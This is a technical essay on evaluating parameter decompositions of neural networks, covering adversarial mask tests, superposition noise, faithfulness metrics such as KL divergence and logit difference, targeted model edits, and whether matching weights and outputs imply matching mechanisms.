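Adversarial removals would also fail to detect some missing parts. In the earlier example, the output is the larger of two masks, a and b. If a decomposition marks only the first component as needed, a stays at 1 and the output is 1 for any value of b. If it marks only the second, b stays at 1 and the output is 1 for any value of a. All three tests accept both answers, although the two have no component in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for a similar situation, in which two circuits match the model closely but overlap very little.

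Minimality makes this worse, since it penalises a decomposition for including both components. Finding the missing backup requires removing the known component and seeing what takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this by looking for components whose removal matters more once the known ones are gone. In the example, it would find the second component after removing the first. The worst-case test never removes both, because it must leave intact any component that the decomposition marks as fully needed.

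## Can the worst-case requirement be too strict?

An adversarial test can also reject decompositions that seem good. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves point out that an unrestricted search for harmful masks can combine thousands of tiny, harmless effects into one large effect. They therefore don't think complete robustness is desirable, which leaves open how much robustness to require.

### Noise from idle circuits

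The problem comes from superposition, which lets a network hold more circuits than it has neurons. Circuits can share neurons because only a few are active on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, as long as no two are active at once.

Sharing adds noise because the circuits read and write along directions that overlap slightly. In 768 dimensions, the width of the VPD language model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. A circuit that is idle on an input still picks up a little of what other circuits have written and adds a small error to the output. The network works despite this noise because the errors from different circuits are unrelated and largely cancel.

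Suppose 10,000 components are idle on some input, and each adds either +0.001 or −0.001 to a single output number. Assume the signs are random, equally likely and independent.

With all the components in place, the total is usually close to zero. Each contribution has a variance of 0.001², and the variances of independent contributions add, so the total has a variance of 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is √0.01 = 0.1.

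An adversary can instead keep the positive contributions and remove the negative ones. About 5,000 contributions are positive, so they add up to 5,000 × 0.001 = 5, or 50 times the ordinary noise.

The earlier example with 100 small contributions used the same arithmetic to show what random sampling misses. Here the arithmetic suggests that the adversarial test is too strict, because these components behave as idle components should. Removing all 10,000 typically changes the output by only 0.1, and random masks change it by about 0.06.

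A decomposition could satisfy the strict requirement only by marking nearly all of the 10,000 components as needed. To keep the worst change down to 0.1, it could leave no more than about 200 free to be masked, since half of 200 contributions of 0.001 add up to 0.1. The other 9,800 would need a causal importance of 1 on an input where the network makes no real use of them.

Braun and colleagues' definition of an inactive component in APD lets the output vary by an amount on the order of ε, the noise that superposition already causes in the original network's output. In the illustration, ε is 0.1, so a change of 5 is far outside that allowance. With n idle components, the adversary's total is √n/2 times the ordinary noise. This ratio grows with n, so no fixed multiple of ε would always be enough.

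*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives some evidence that real adversaries exploit superposition. It studies images and other inputs with changes that are too small to notice but still fool a network. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. The second effect also appeared in ResNet18, an image classifier. These attacks change the input, not the weights, so the results make the argument about masks more plausible but don't test it.

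### Sharing one mask across many inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same sources for every text in a batch, so that it can no longer tune its choices to the noise on a single text.

Suppose the adversary in the illustration has to choose one mask for 128 inputs, and each component's sign also varies independently from input to input. Keeping a component now raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others. To raise the output as much as possible on average, the adversary adds up each component's contributions over all 128 inputs and keeps the component only if the sum is positive. The result follows in three steps:

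1. The sum for one component has a typical size of 0.001 × √128, or about 0.0113.
2. The adversary gains this sum when it is positive and nothing when it is negative. For a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the average gain is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, times the typical size. That gives 0.0045 per component.
3. Over 10,000 components the gain is about 45, which is 0.35 for each of the 128 inputs.

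Sharing the mask therefore reduces the change from 5 to 0.35. An adversary that raised some outputs and lowered others could cause a slightly larger change, but the typical change would stay below 0.6. A change of 0.35 is still above the ordinary noise of 0.1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a batch of about 1,600 inputs.

Systematic faults are still exposed. If each component had the same sign on every input, one mask would work for the whole batch and the change would still be 5. The cancelling pair is also exposed, because setting a = 1 and b = 0 does damage wherever the pair is active.

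Bushnaq and colleagues defend this distinction by considering how people use decompositions. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents needed only in biological contexts, and applies the same mask to every text. That mask is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the model would misbehave only on that text. A systematic fault is more serious because the same mask could disrupt many texts unrelated to biology.

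Averaging over a batch can hide rare failures. If a mask causes a KL divergence of 10 on one text in 128 and none on the others, the average is less than 0.08.

Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would share one set of sources across the entire dataset, but this would take too much computation during training, so they use persistent sources as an approximation.

Sharing is impossible when researchers prune the model for a single prompt, as they did to obtain the 150-subcomponent pronoun graph. The adversary then controls only the subcomponents whose original causal importance on the prompt was above zero, about 200 at an average token position. All other subcomponents and the remainders get random masks. In the illustration, an adversary controlling only 200 components could produce a change of 0.1, no more than the ordinary noise.

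This restriction relies on the trained predictor to identify idle subcomponents correctly. If the predictor wrongly gives a subcomponent zero importance, the adversary cannot attack that subcomponent. Graphs pruned this way have therefore passed a weaker test than the formal requirement.

### What longer attacks find

Even with shared sources, the VPD decomposition fails badly once the attack is long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

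| Update steps | KL divergence | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | – |
| 40 | 1.35 | 1.6 times |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2.8 times |
| 160 | 25.3 | 6.6 times |
| 320 | 40.2 | 1.6 times |

At 20 steps, the masked model's text is not yet complete nonsense. By 160 steps, the model is much worse than one that ignores its input. Random guessing cannot give a KL divergence above 10.8, so the masked model must be giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the original model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the any-combination requirement as only partially satisfied.

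One reading is that the decomposition is defective because the predictor has marked subcomponents as unneeded even though some combination of them matters a great deal. Sharing the sources across texts was meant to rule out attacks that depend on the noise in individual texts, so a single set of sources that ruins predictions across 128 texts looks like a systematic fault.

The other reading is that the test is still too strict. The adversary can adjust thousands of masks against only 128 texts. As the illustration shows, a batch of that size reduces tuning to noise but doesn't eliminate it. A real network also has several layers, and a disturbance in one can grow in the next, so the simple sum may underestimate the effect of noise.

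Applying harmful masks found on one batch, unchanged, to new texts could help distinguish exploited noise from a systematic fault. In the illustration, if the adversary had only exploited noise, the change would fall from 0.35 to about 0.07, because the signs on the new inputs would be unrelated to its choices. A systematic fault would still produce the full change. The figures for longer attacks can't distinguish the two on their own, since they measure damage on the texts used to choose the masks.

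Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect or want robustness to arbitrarily long attacks, but they say their decomposition is less robust than they would like. They suspect that substantially more robustness is achievable, and they describe their current search as relatively primitive.

They also concede that idle circuits are slightly involved in producing the output. In their view, a description that leaves these circuits out is mostly faithful and fails only in extremely rare cases, which require a very particular set of removals on a very particular input. They think a much shorter description is worth those failures. That is reasonable for noise, but not for a failure that a 160-step search finds on a whole batch.

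They also propose training a predictor to rank subcomponents by how much accuracy is lost when they are left out. A researcher could then choose a short, rough description of how the model handles an input or a longer, more accurate one. Noise would still limit the short descriptions, but the method would no longer have to treat a tiny influence as either essential or absent.

### Testing pieces instead of whole components

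Some of the strictness may come from testing rank-one subcomponents when the requirement is about components. A rank-two component consists of two subcomponents, and VPD gives each its own mask. If neither is needed, the two masks can take any pair of values in the unit square. If one mask controlled the whole component, only the pairs on the diagonal, where both values are equal, would be permitted.

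The cancelling pair passes everywhere on the diagonal, where both masks are equal, and fails almost everywhere else. If its two halves belong to one mechanism, those failures come from splitting the mechanism and don't show that the network depends on it for that input. Anything that passes the separate test also passes the grouped one, because the separate test covers every combination of removals, including removing the pieces together.

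Grouping would also limit what an adversary can do with noise. If the 10,000 idle components in the illustration formed 1,000 groups of ten, with one mask per group, the contributions within each group would partly cancel, and the adversary's total on a single input would fall from 5 to about 1.2.

But researchers need a reason to group pieces other than that they fail the test. Otherwise, repeated grouping would eventually lead back to the loophole of treating the whole network as one component.

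Bushnaq and colleagues base theirs on description length, as Braun and colleagues did for APD. After training, they look at how often subcomponents are needed at the same token position, and repeatedly merge groups where this shortens the description. For two subcomponents that are needed equally often, merging helps if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ k) / 2

Among positions that need one subcomponent, q is the fraction that also need the other. The number of groups is k, and α is the penalty for each unit of rank. With k = 10,000 and α = 10, the two subcomponents should merge if q is above about 0.6.

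The method considers only subcomponents needed at the same position, so it can miss an attention mechanism whose parts act on different words. Bushnaq and colleagues also didn't tune α carefully. The method groups subcomponents after training, when the adversary has already tested each subcomponent separately. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems, but they suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training and choose masks based on those groups.

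A separate set of experiments at Goodfire supports grouping by joint use. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would work better. This measure compares how small changes to each piece would affect the output. On 20 SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by joint use scored 0.99 and Fisher similarity scored −0.01, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The procedure was given the correct number of groups, which made the task easier than it would be in an unfamiliar network.

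The 67-million-parameter language model has no known groups to compare with, so Mayner measured how well a limited number of groups could reproduce its predictions. Joint use again did better than the alternatives. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups selected by joint use restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her" when everything else was off, while the groups selected by two other measures restored almost none. However, the groups selected by those two measures disrupted unrelated predictions less.

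These results make grouped masks a realistic option. Repeating the attack with one mask per group would show how much of the KL divergence of 40.2 comes from separating components within the same group.

### Removals that people would really make

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical criterion, they suggest starting with the combinations of subcomponents that someone might want to remove and the inputs on which the edited model should still work. If those removals are unlikely to be harmful, the existence of other, harmful removals may not matter. A harmful removal might also do little damage if it affects only a few inputs.

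In the first of two editing experiments on the VPD language model, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". This is harder than replacing one token with another, because colons and similar characters mostly appear in ordinary text. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character elsewhere. In one of these, they kept the read direction and changed the write direction to strongly promote "o".

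The edit worked as intended, with some side effects. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a weight matrix, to produce the same behaviour. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable task and that this was the first editing technique they tried.

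In the second experiment, a fine-tuning case study from 2026, the researcher tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher first adjusted the strengths of 16 subcomponents associated with German. This worked well with very little German training text, but it often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian too. According to the automatically generated labels, this happened because most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone.

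Adjusting only that subcomponent, using about four tokens of German text for training, reduced German predictions to the level of random guessing while raising cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters of rank one or four, spread over the whole model, needed 32 tokens to do as well. Predictions in French and Spanish were almost unaffected, even though the training objective protected only English. Predictions in Italian did get worse, and further inspection suggested that the subcomponent was not specific to German.

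The comparison favours the subcomponent in one respect, because finding and labelling it took far more than four tokens of German. VPD had already processed a great deal of German text when it produced the decomposition, and the labels drew on examples from that text. This was also an exploratory study of one language. Even so, the protection of French and Spanish would be hard to explain if the subcomponent were an arbitrary piece of the weights.

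Both experiments support the practical criterion to some extent. A decomposition that fails completely under a 320-step attack was still good enough for targeted edits. The damage to Italian was probably unrelated to the weaknesses that the adversary exploits. If the model needs that subcomponent for Italian text, changing it should do harm, and the mistake was in the subcomponent's label.

However, neither edit was a permitted mask. The emoticon edit replaced the direction in which a subcomponent writes. The best German edit reversed the subcomponent's sign, equivalent to a mask below 0, and a less effective alternative greatly amplified it, equivalent to a mask above 1. A subcomponent could be harmless at every strength from 0 to 1 and still be harmful at −5 or +20, because a small activation that normally has no effect could become a large one. The worst-case requirement is therefore too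 strict for these edits because it covers thousands of combinations that nobody would use, and too weak because it leaves out the changes that the researchers made.

### Can the criterion be fixed in advance?

A practical criterion is easy to satisfy if researchers decide which removals count after seeing the results. They can dismiss a failed edit as unrealistic or present a successful one as typical. Choices can also change in the normal course of work, as in the German study, where the researcher narrowed 16 subcomponents to one after seeing the labels and the damage to other languages. This was sensible engineering, but it can't serve as an unbiased test of the decomposition.

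Researchers can write a test plan before running any tests. For the VPD decomposition, the plan could include deleting each of the 9,972 subcomponents in use individually, a random sample of their roughly 50 million pairs, and every set of subcomponents that a chosen topic needs. It would specify the texts on which the model must still work and the largest acceptable error. If researchers expect to reverse or amplify subcomponents, the plan would also include masks outside the usual range.

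Such a plan is least reliable for edits that an optimizer chooses. Fine-tuning adjusts strengths by following gradients, as the adversary does, although with a different aim. It is unlikely to find a harmful combination with one adjustable number, but with thousands it could find one that no hand-picked list of removals would have covered, particularly on inputs that the training objective doesn't constrain. The rank-one adapters in the German study, which had about 55,000 adjustable numbers, occasionally caused a serious drop in the model's performance on English text of a kind absent from their training data. Testing for such edits in advance would require running the same kind of fine-tuning on sample tasks and then checking the model on unrelated text.

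People who publish a decomposition also can't foresee every use others will make of it. They can set a criterion for particular uses and report which removals they tested, on which texts and with what error. A researcher who wants to make a different kind of edit would then know to test it herself.

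## How closeness of outputs is measured

An error figure for a masked network means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. Researchers use several formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of masked networks in opposite orders. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers are largely free to choose which formula they use.

| Measure | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
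| Mean squared error | Average of (y − y′)² | Toy networks that output numbers |
| KL divergence | Σ P log(P/Q) | Training and testing VPD; searching for circuits |
| Cross-entropy | −log Q(correct token) | Language models on real text |
| Logit difference recovered | 100 × (masked network's difference) / (original's difference) | Tasks with one right and one wrong answer |
| Top-k agreement | Share of positions where the original's first choice is among the masked network's top k | Tasks with short answers |

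Here y and y′ are the outputs of the original and masked networks, and P and Q are the probabilities those networks assign to each possible next token. The logarithms are natural, so KL divergence and cross-entropy are measured in nats.

### What each measure can miss

Mean squared error suits networks whose outputs are quantities, but it fits language models badly. Adding 5 to every logit gives a mean squared error of 25 but leaves every probability unchanged. When applied to probabilities, mean squared error understates changes to rare tokens. Cutting a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes it a hundred times rarer but adds only about 0.0001 to the squared error. Squaring also gives large errors extra weight. An error of 10 on one input counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 under the squared difference, but only as much as ten under the absolute difference. *Hypothesis Testing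 the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) allows either way of measuring the difference between two scores.

Logit difference recovered uses only two tokens from the vocabulary. Suppose the original network gives logits of 5 to "her", 2 to "his" and 3 to "the". If masking lowers the logits of "her" and "his" by 4 each, the difference between them is still 3, so the score is 100%. But the probability of "her" has fallen from 84% to 12%, and "the" is now the top prediction at 88%.

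The formula also becomes unreliable when the original has almost no preference, because it divides by a number close to zero. For example, if the original's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 20,000% on the second, for an average of about 10,000%. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the original's average difference instead gives about 125%. Small denominators like this would explain the extreme outliers that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

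Top-k agreement is the easiest measure to interpret, since with k = 1 it is the fraction of cases in which the two networks would give the same answer, but it is also the coarsest. If the original network gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the masked network reverses them, the answer changes although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, the answer stays the same although the KL divergence is 0.33.

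In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such conflicts affect the choice of a circuit. They ran four search methods, including ACDC, on four language-model tasks and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence did worse on new prompts. Doing worse meant giving the original model's answer less often on three of the tasks, and giving fewer valid answers on the fourth, which involves comparing years.

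The same conflict appeared without any search, in circuits made by randomly swapping parts of published ones. In 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these circuits, the one with the lower KL divergence was worse, scoring 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points lower on average.

Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their answers and conclude that KL divergence picks the wrong circuit. The same pairs could also be evidence against answer agreement, because a circuit can give the right answers with badly wrong probabilities. Some of the smaller reversals are probably due to chance, since the two scores came from different sets of 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues also trace part of the problem to the replacement values that a circuit receives from ablated parts.

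### Matching the original and doing the task

Cross-entropy on the correct token has a different weakness, because it is calculated without the original network. The table shows how misleading this can be on the princess prompt. It compares the original model with the pruned graph of 150 subcomponents, treating all other words as a single alternative.

| Network | Probability of "her" | Cross-entropy on "her" | KL divergence from the original |
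|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0 |
| Graph, random masks | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.18 |
| Graph, adversarial masks | 0.443 | 0.814 | 0.04 |

For random masks, the divergence is

0.586 log(0.586/0.999) + 0.414 log(0.414/0.001) = −0.31 + 2.49 = 2.18

By cross-entropy, the graph does far better than the original under random masks and worse than the original under adversarial masks. By KL divergence, random masks change the output much more than adversarial masks do. Both divergences are approximate, since counting the other words separately could only increase them, and because 0.999 is rounded, the 2.18 could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.5. The adversarial masks would have the larger divergence only if they had also greatly changed the relative probabilities of the other words, which a test on "her" alone can't rule out.

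Bushnaq and colleagues fitted this graph using cross-entropy on "her", which does not penalize a probability above 0.586. VPD itself trains on the KL divergence over all tokens at all positions, which does penalize a probability above that value.

A circuit that outperforms its network has failed to reproduce some of the network's behavior. The original model gives 41% of its probability to words other than "her", and some part of the model causes this. A circuit that gives them 0.1% has lost that part or its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the near-perfect scores of their smallest graphs as a further sign that the graphs are unfaithful. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) likewise argues that an ideal circuit replicates the full model instead of getting the best score on the task.

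Some researchers do want to know which parts help with a task, and for them a high score is a success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that people use the word "faithfulness" for both aims. They begin with one ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Two scores summarize f across circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole network, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and zero is best. If f were 1 at every size, the CPR would be 1 and the CMD would be 0. If f were 1.4 at every size, the CPR would improve to 1.4 but the CMD would worsen to 0.4.

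*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between such methods, uses both scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes part of the CMD, because a method that correctly identifies components with a strong negative effect will add them to its circuit early, which lowers f and makes the CMD worse. This objection has some force when the aim is to rank search methods. But when the aim is to show that a masked network reproduces the original, a ratio of 1.4 is as much an error as a ratio of 0.6.

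### Which distribution comes first

The KL divergence changes if P and Q trade places. VPD puts the original first, and for the graph under random masks this gives 2.18. With the masked network first, the result is

0.999 log(0.999/0.586) + 0.001 log(0.001/0.414) = 0.53

KL divergence weights each word by its probability in the distribution that comes first. If the original network's distribution comes first, the other words have a total weight of 0.41, so the divergence is large when the masked network nearly eliminates them. Their weight is only 0.001 if the masked network's distribution comes first.

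If the original instead gave "her" 0.999 and the masked network gave it 0.586, the figures would reverse, and the divergence would be 0.53 with the original first and 2.18 with the masked network first. VPD's order therefore penalizes a masked network more for ruling out something the original considers possible than for merely being less certain. This seems the right choice for a test of faithfulness, because the small pronoun graphs fail by dropping the alternatives.

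It also means the divergence has no upper limit. In the princess example, each further tenfold cut in the probability left for other words would add about 0.95 to the divergence. A few extremely confident mistakes, like those under long attacks, can therefore make up most of an average.

### VPD's scores under different masks

Bushnaq and colleagues report cross-entropy on held-out text for several kinds of mask. Rounded masks keep a subcomponent whole if its causal importance is above a cutoff and remove it otherwise. Every row after the first leaves out the remainder Δ.

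| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Rounded, cutoff 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Rounded, cutoff 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Rounded, cutoff 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number of tokens rises to 17 with random masks and to about 20 with masks rounded at a cutoff of 0.5.

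The rise in cross-entropy understates how much masking changes the predictions. Random masks raise cross-entropy by 0.13, but the KL divergence from the original model under random masks is 0.24, even though those masks apply to only a random selection of the matrices at each position. The two numbers would be equal if real text followed the original model's probabilities exactly. Because the original model is imperfect, some of the changes move its predictions closer to the real text, which offsets part of the rise in cross-entropy.

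The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same cross-entropy as the masked network. The original's cross-entropy fell gradually to 2.71 over 100,000 training steps, so a score of 26.9% means that the masked network predicts text about as well as the original did after 26,900 steps.

Models improve quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so the same change in cross-entropy moves the score more near the top of this scale than further down. Leaving out Δ raises cross-entropy by just 0.01 but lowers the score by 17.6 percentage points. Going from the best rounded masks to the worst raises cross-entropy by 0.08 but lowers the score by only 3.8 points. The measure is useful for showing that a hundredth of a nat can represent a lot of learning, but it doesn't measure the share of the model's mechanisms that a decomposition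 has captured.

The percentages may even be slightly too high. The original model's learning rate fell throughout training, and models often improve as it falls. A model trained for only 26,900 steps, with the full learning rate schedule compressed to fit, would probably have done better than the original did at that step.

Bushnaq and colleagues found only one published result to compare with VPD's. It used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations using only a few of its latents at a time. An autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. VPD appears to do better, recovering 8% to 27% while decomposing all the layers of its model.

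The comparison is loose for several reasons. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, it assumes that both models had a similar balance between size and amount of training. An error of 0.05 would give a score of 50% if the second half of a model's training lowered its cross-entropy by only 0.05, but a much higher score if it lowered it by 0.2. GPT-4 is also vastly larger than a model with 67 million parameters. Finally, an autoencoder runs on its active latents alone, so rounded masks are a closer match for it than random ones. With rounded masks, VPD recovers 8.0% to 11.8%, about the same as the autoencoder.

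### What the average covers

Each of VPD's scores is an average over token positions and texts, and the score for random masks is also an average over masks. Averaging over any of these can hide a failure. An error of 2.18 on one pronoun in a text of 512 tokens adds only 0.004 to that text's average divergence. VPD's average of 0.24 under random masks could come from a small error at every position or from an error of 2.18 at about one position in nine. Small errors everywhere would hardly matter to someone studying pronouns, but the larger errors could ruin the study.

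Most positions are also irrelevant to any particular task, and many are easy to predict. Almost any functioning language model can predict the second half of a long word from the first. Circuit researchers keep such positions out of their averages by scoring only the positions where the answer appears, which makes those averages hard to compare with averages over running text.

Averaging signed scores can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit that recovers 150% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 50% on the other half averages exactly 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore say that an ideal circuit's score should vary little from prompt to prompt. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative.

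The measured error also depends on whether the worst case is taken before or after averaging over texts. VPD's adversary shares its masks across a batch, so the reported error is usually lower than the average of each text's own worst case.

### Looking for the worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst inputs instead of the average one. They tested three published circuits, which perform the IOI task, complete a span of years with a later year, and predict the next parameter name in the description of a Python function (the docstring task). For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's on all one million pairs.

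| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The IOI circuit's worst result is worse than random guessing, whose divergence can't exceed 10.8 with GPT-2's vocabulary. Its worst prompts often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one altered prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt it was completing.

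The year circuit performed best. Its worst pairs combined a late starting year, such as 94, which has few valid answers, with replacement activations from a year ending in 01, for which almost any answer is valid. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases, so a test of top-1 agreement on those cases would have shown no difference.

The means are high partly because the test is harsh. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired every ordinary prompt with every altered one, whereas the original IOI data changed only the names and kept the object and place the same.

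They also worked out how many samples a claim about rare failures requires. With 1,049 independent samples, a researcher can use the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile of the divergence and be right at least 95% of the time. To bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, using the sample's 99.95th percentile, she needs 31,236 samples. Sampling can't provide a similar guarantee for the maximum, because an input she never draws could be far worse than all the others.

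Later work has adopted this approach only in part. VPD searches for the worst masks but averages the resulting error over texts. Geng and colleagues still average over positions, replacement prompts and test prompts. Hadad and colleagues go beyond sampling and prove limits for every image in a neighbourhood, though only for small classifiers. Researchers already calculate the individual errors, so reporting high percentiles over inputs alongside the mean would take little extra work.

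### Why output error needs L0 beside it

A decomposition can lower any of these errors by treating more subcomponents as necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say the two most important figures for judging a decomposition are L0 and the error under freshly chosen adversarial masks. They add that L0 should be well below the rank of the original matrices, or the decomposition hasn't simplified anything.

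One decomposition is clearly better than another if it has lower error at the same L0 or lower L0 at the same error. If one has half the error but ten times the L0, neither is clearly better on these two measures alone.

Even equal counts of active parts can be misleading, because methods count different things. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, whereas a VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts in three ways when they compared VPD with transcoders. VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity under all three counts.

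VPD was trained on the network's output, while the transcoders were trained to match activations layer by layer, so a test on outputs favoured VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. It still held up better than the transcoders when the evaluation measure differed from the training measure.

Researchers can also undercount what they keep. Some circuit evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

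To avoid choosing a single arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues test circuits in *MIB* at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and calculate the area across all of them. But their formula, as written, gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with more than 10% of the connections make up nine-tenths of the range, so the circuits small enough for people to read have little influence on the score.

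### No agreed threshold

Nobody has established how small the error must be for a masked network to count as close enough to the original. Mueller and colleagues describe the measures for circuits as largely unstandardised and say of the one they use, logit difference, that "no choice of *m* [the measure] is perfect". Individual studies set limits, such as the task loss of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues required of their circuits, but each limit applies to one measure on one set of tasks.

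A partial substitute is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* estimates how likely its circuits are to be more faithful than random ones, but this is a weak test.

A general threshold would also have to suit people who use the same output for different purposes. Someone who only wants to know which pronoun the model predicts could accept the divergence of 2.18 in the princess example, because "her" remains the top prediction. The same masked network would be unsuitable for someone studying how the model represents uncertainty, because it gives "her" a probability close to 1, while the original gives it only 0.586.

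## Do matching weights and outputs show matching mechanisms?

A masked network with zero divergence from the original might still compute its output differently. Parameter decomposition therefore also requires the components to sum to the original weights. Together, the two requirements exclude many false accounts of a network, but not all of them.

### What the weight sum adds

The earlier network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Masking could expose a substitute with weights 6 and 1 only because the components had to sum to the network's weights, which required a leftover component. Without the sum requirement, a decomposition could contain just the substitute and mark it as fully needed. No mask could then vary, so even the worst-case test would give an error of zero.

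The components' weights sum to the original network's weights, which makes the original network one of the cases the masks cover. The tests can therefore expose a substitute that works differently.

Bushnaq and colleagues give another argument for it. Every combination of components is a set of weights the original architecture could have had, so a decomposition can't introduce a kind of computation that the architecture doesn't allow. A transcoder can introduce one because it replaces a layer with a much wider one, often with a different nonlinearity. Its users have to guess in advance what form the network's computation takes. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers were slow to see how much this mattered. Earlier dictionary methods only described a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input and so models the computation.

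The weight sum is still an assumption about how networks are built. To study a network without one of its mechanisms, a researcher needs a set of weights that implements the others. The weight sum requires those weights to equal the original weights minus one fixed piece, regardless of which other mechanisms are also removed. This could fail if removing one mechanism changes the weights that another needs. Some methods don't make this assumption. Christensen and Smith mention one, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for directions in parameter space but fits them to gradients instead of to the weights.

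### An objection about linear maps

In public comments on SPD, one reader argued that the weight-sum loss prevents the method from decomposing anything interesting. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions and then applies a linear map to them, SPD returns the whole map instead of one piece per feature.

Suppose five features are unit vectors pointing in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and a layer copies the plane unchanged. The layer can't be the sum of five rank-one pieces that each copy one feature. A piece UVᵀ that copies feature f must satisfy UVᵀf = f, and we can scale it so that U = f and Vᵀf = 1. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is VᵀU, which is also 1. Five such pieces have a total trace of 5, but the map that copies a plane has a trace of 2. The most obvious choice, ffᵀ for each feature, adds up to 2.5 times the map. A leftover piece can't absorb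 the excess, because it would have to be removable on all five features. It would then map each feature to zero, and because the features span the plane, the piece itself would be zero.

The same argument applies to rotations and reflections, since undoing them turns the problem back into copying.

One of SPD's authors replied that the whole map is the right answer. The layer treats every direction alike and has no separate mechanism for any particular feature, so five pieces would describe the features rather than the computation. SPD splits a matrix further when a nonlinearity after it makes different parts of the matrix matter on different inputs. This reply is convincing for a layer that only copies.

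The reader had also expected the components of a network in superposition to sum to more than its weights, because several computations share the same weights. The author answered that superposition allows more features than dimensions but not more circuits than weights. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, so this limit still allows many circuits, but it doesn't show that SPD would find that many. The author offered a preliminary result from a tiny language model as evidence that SPD can return more components than a matrix has rows or columns, but advised readers not to rely on it much.

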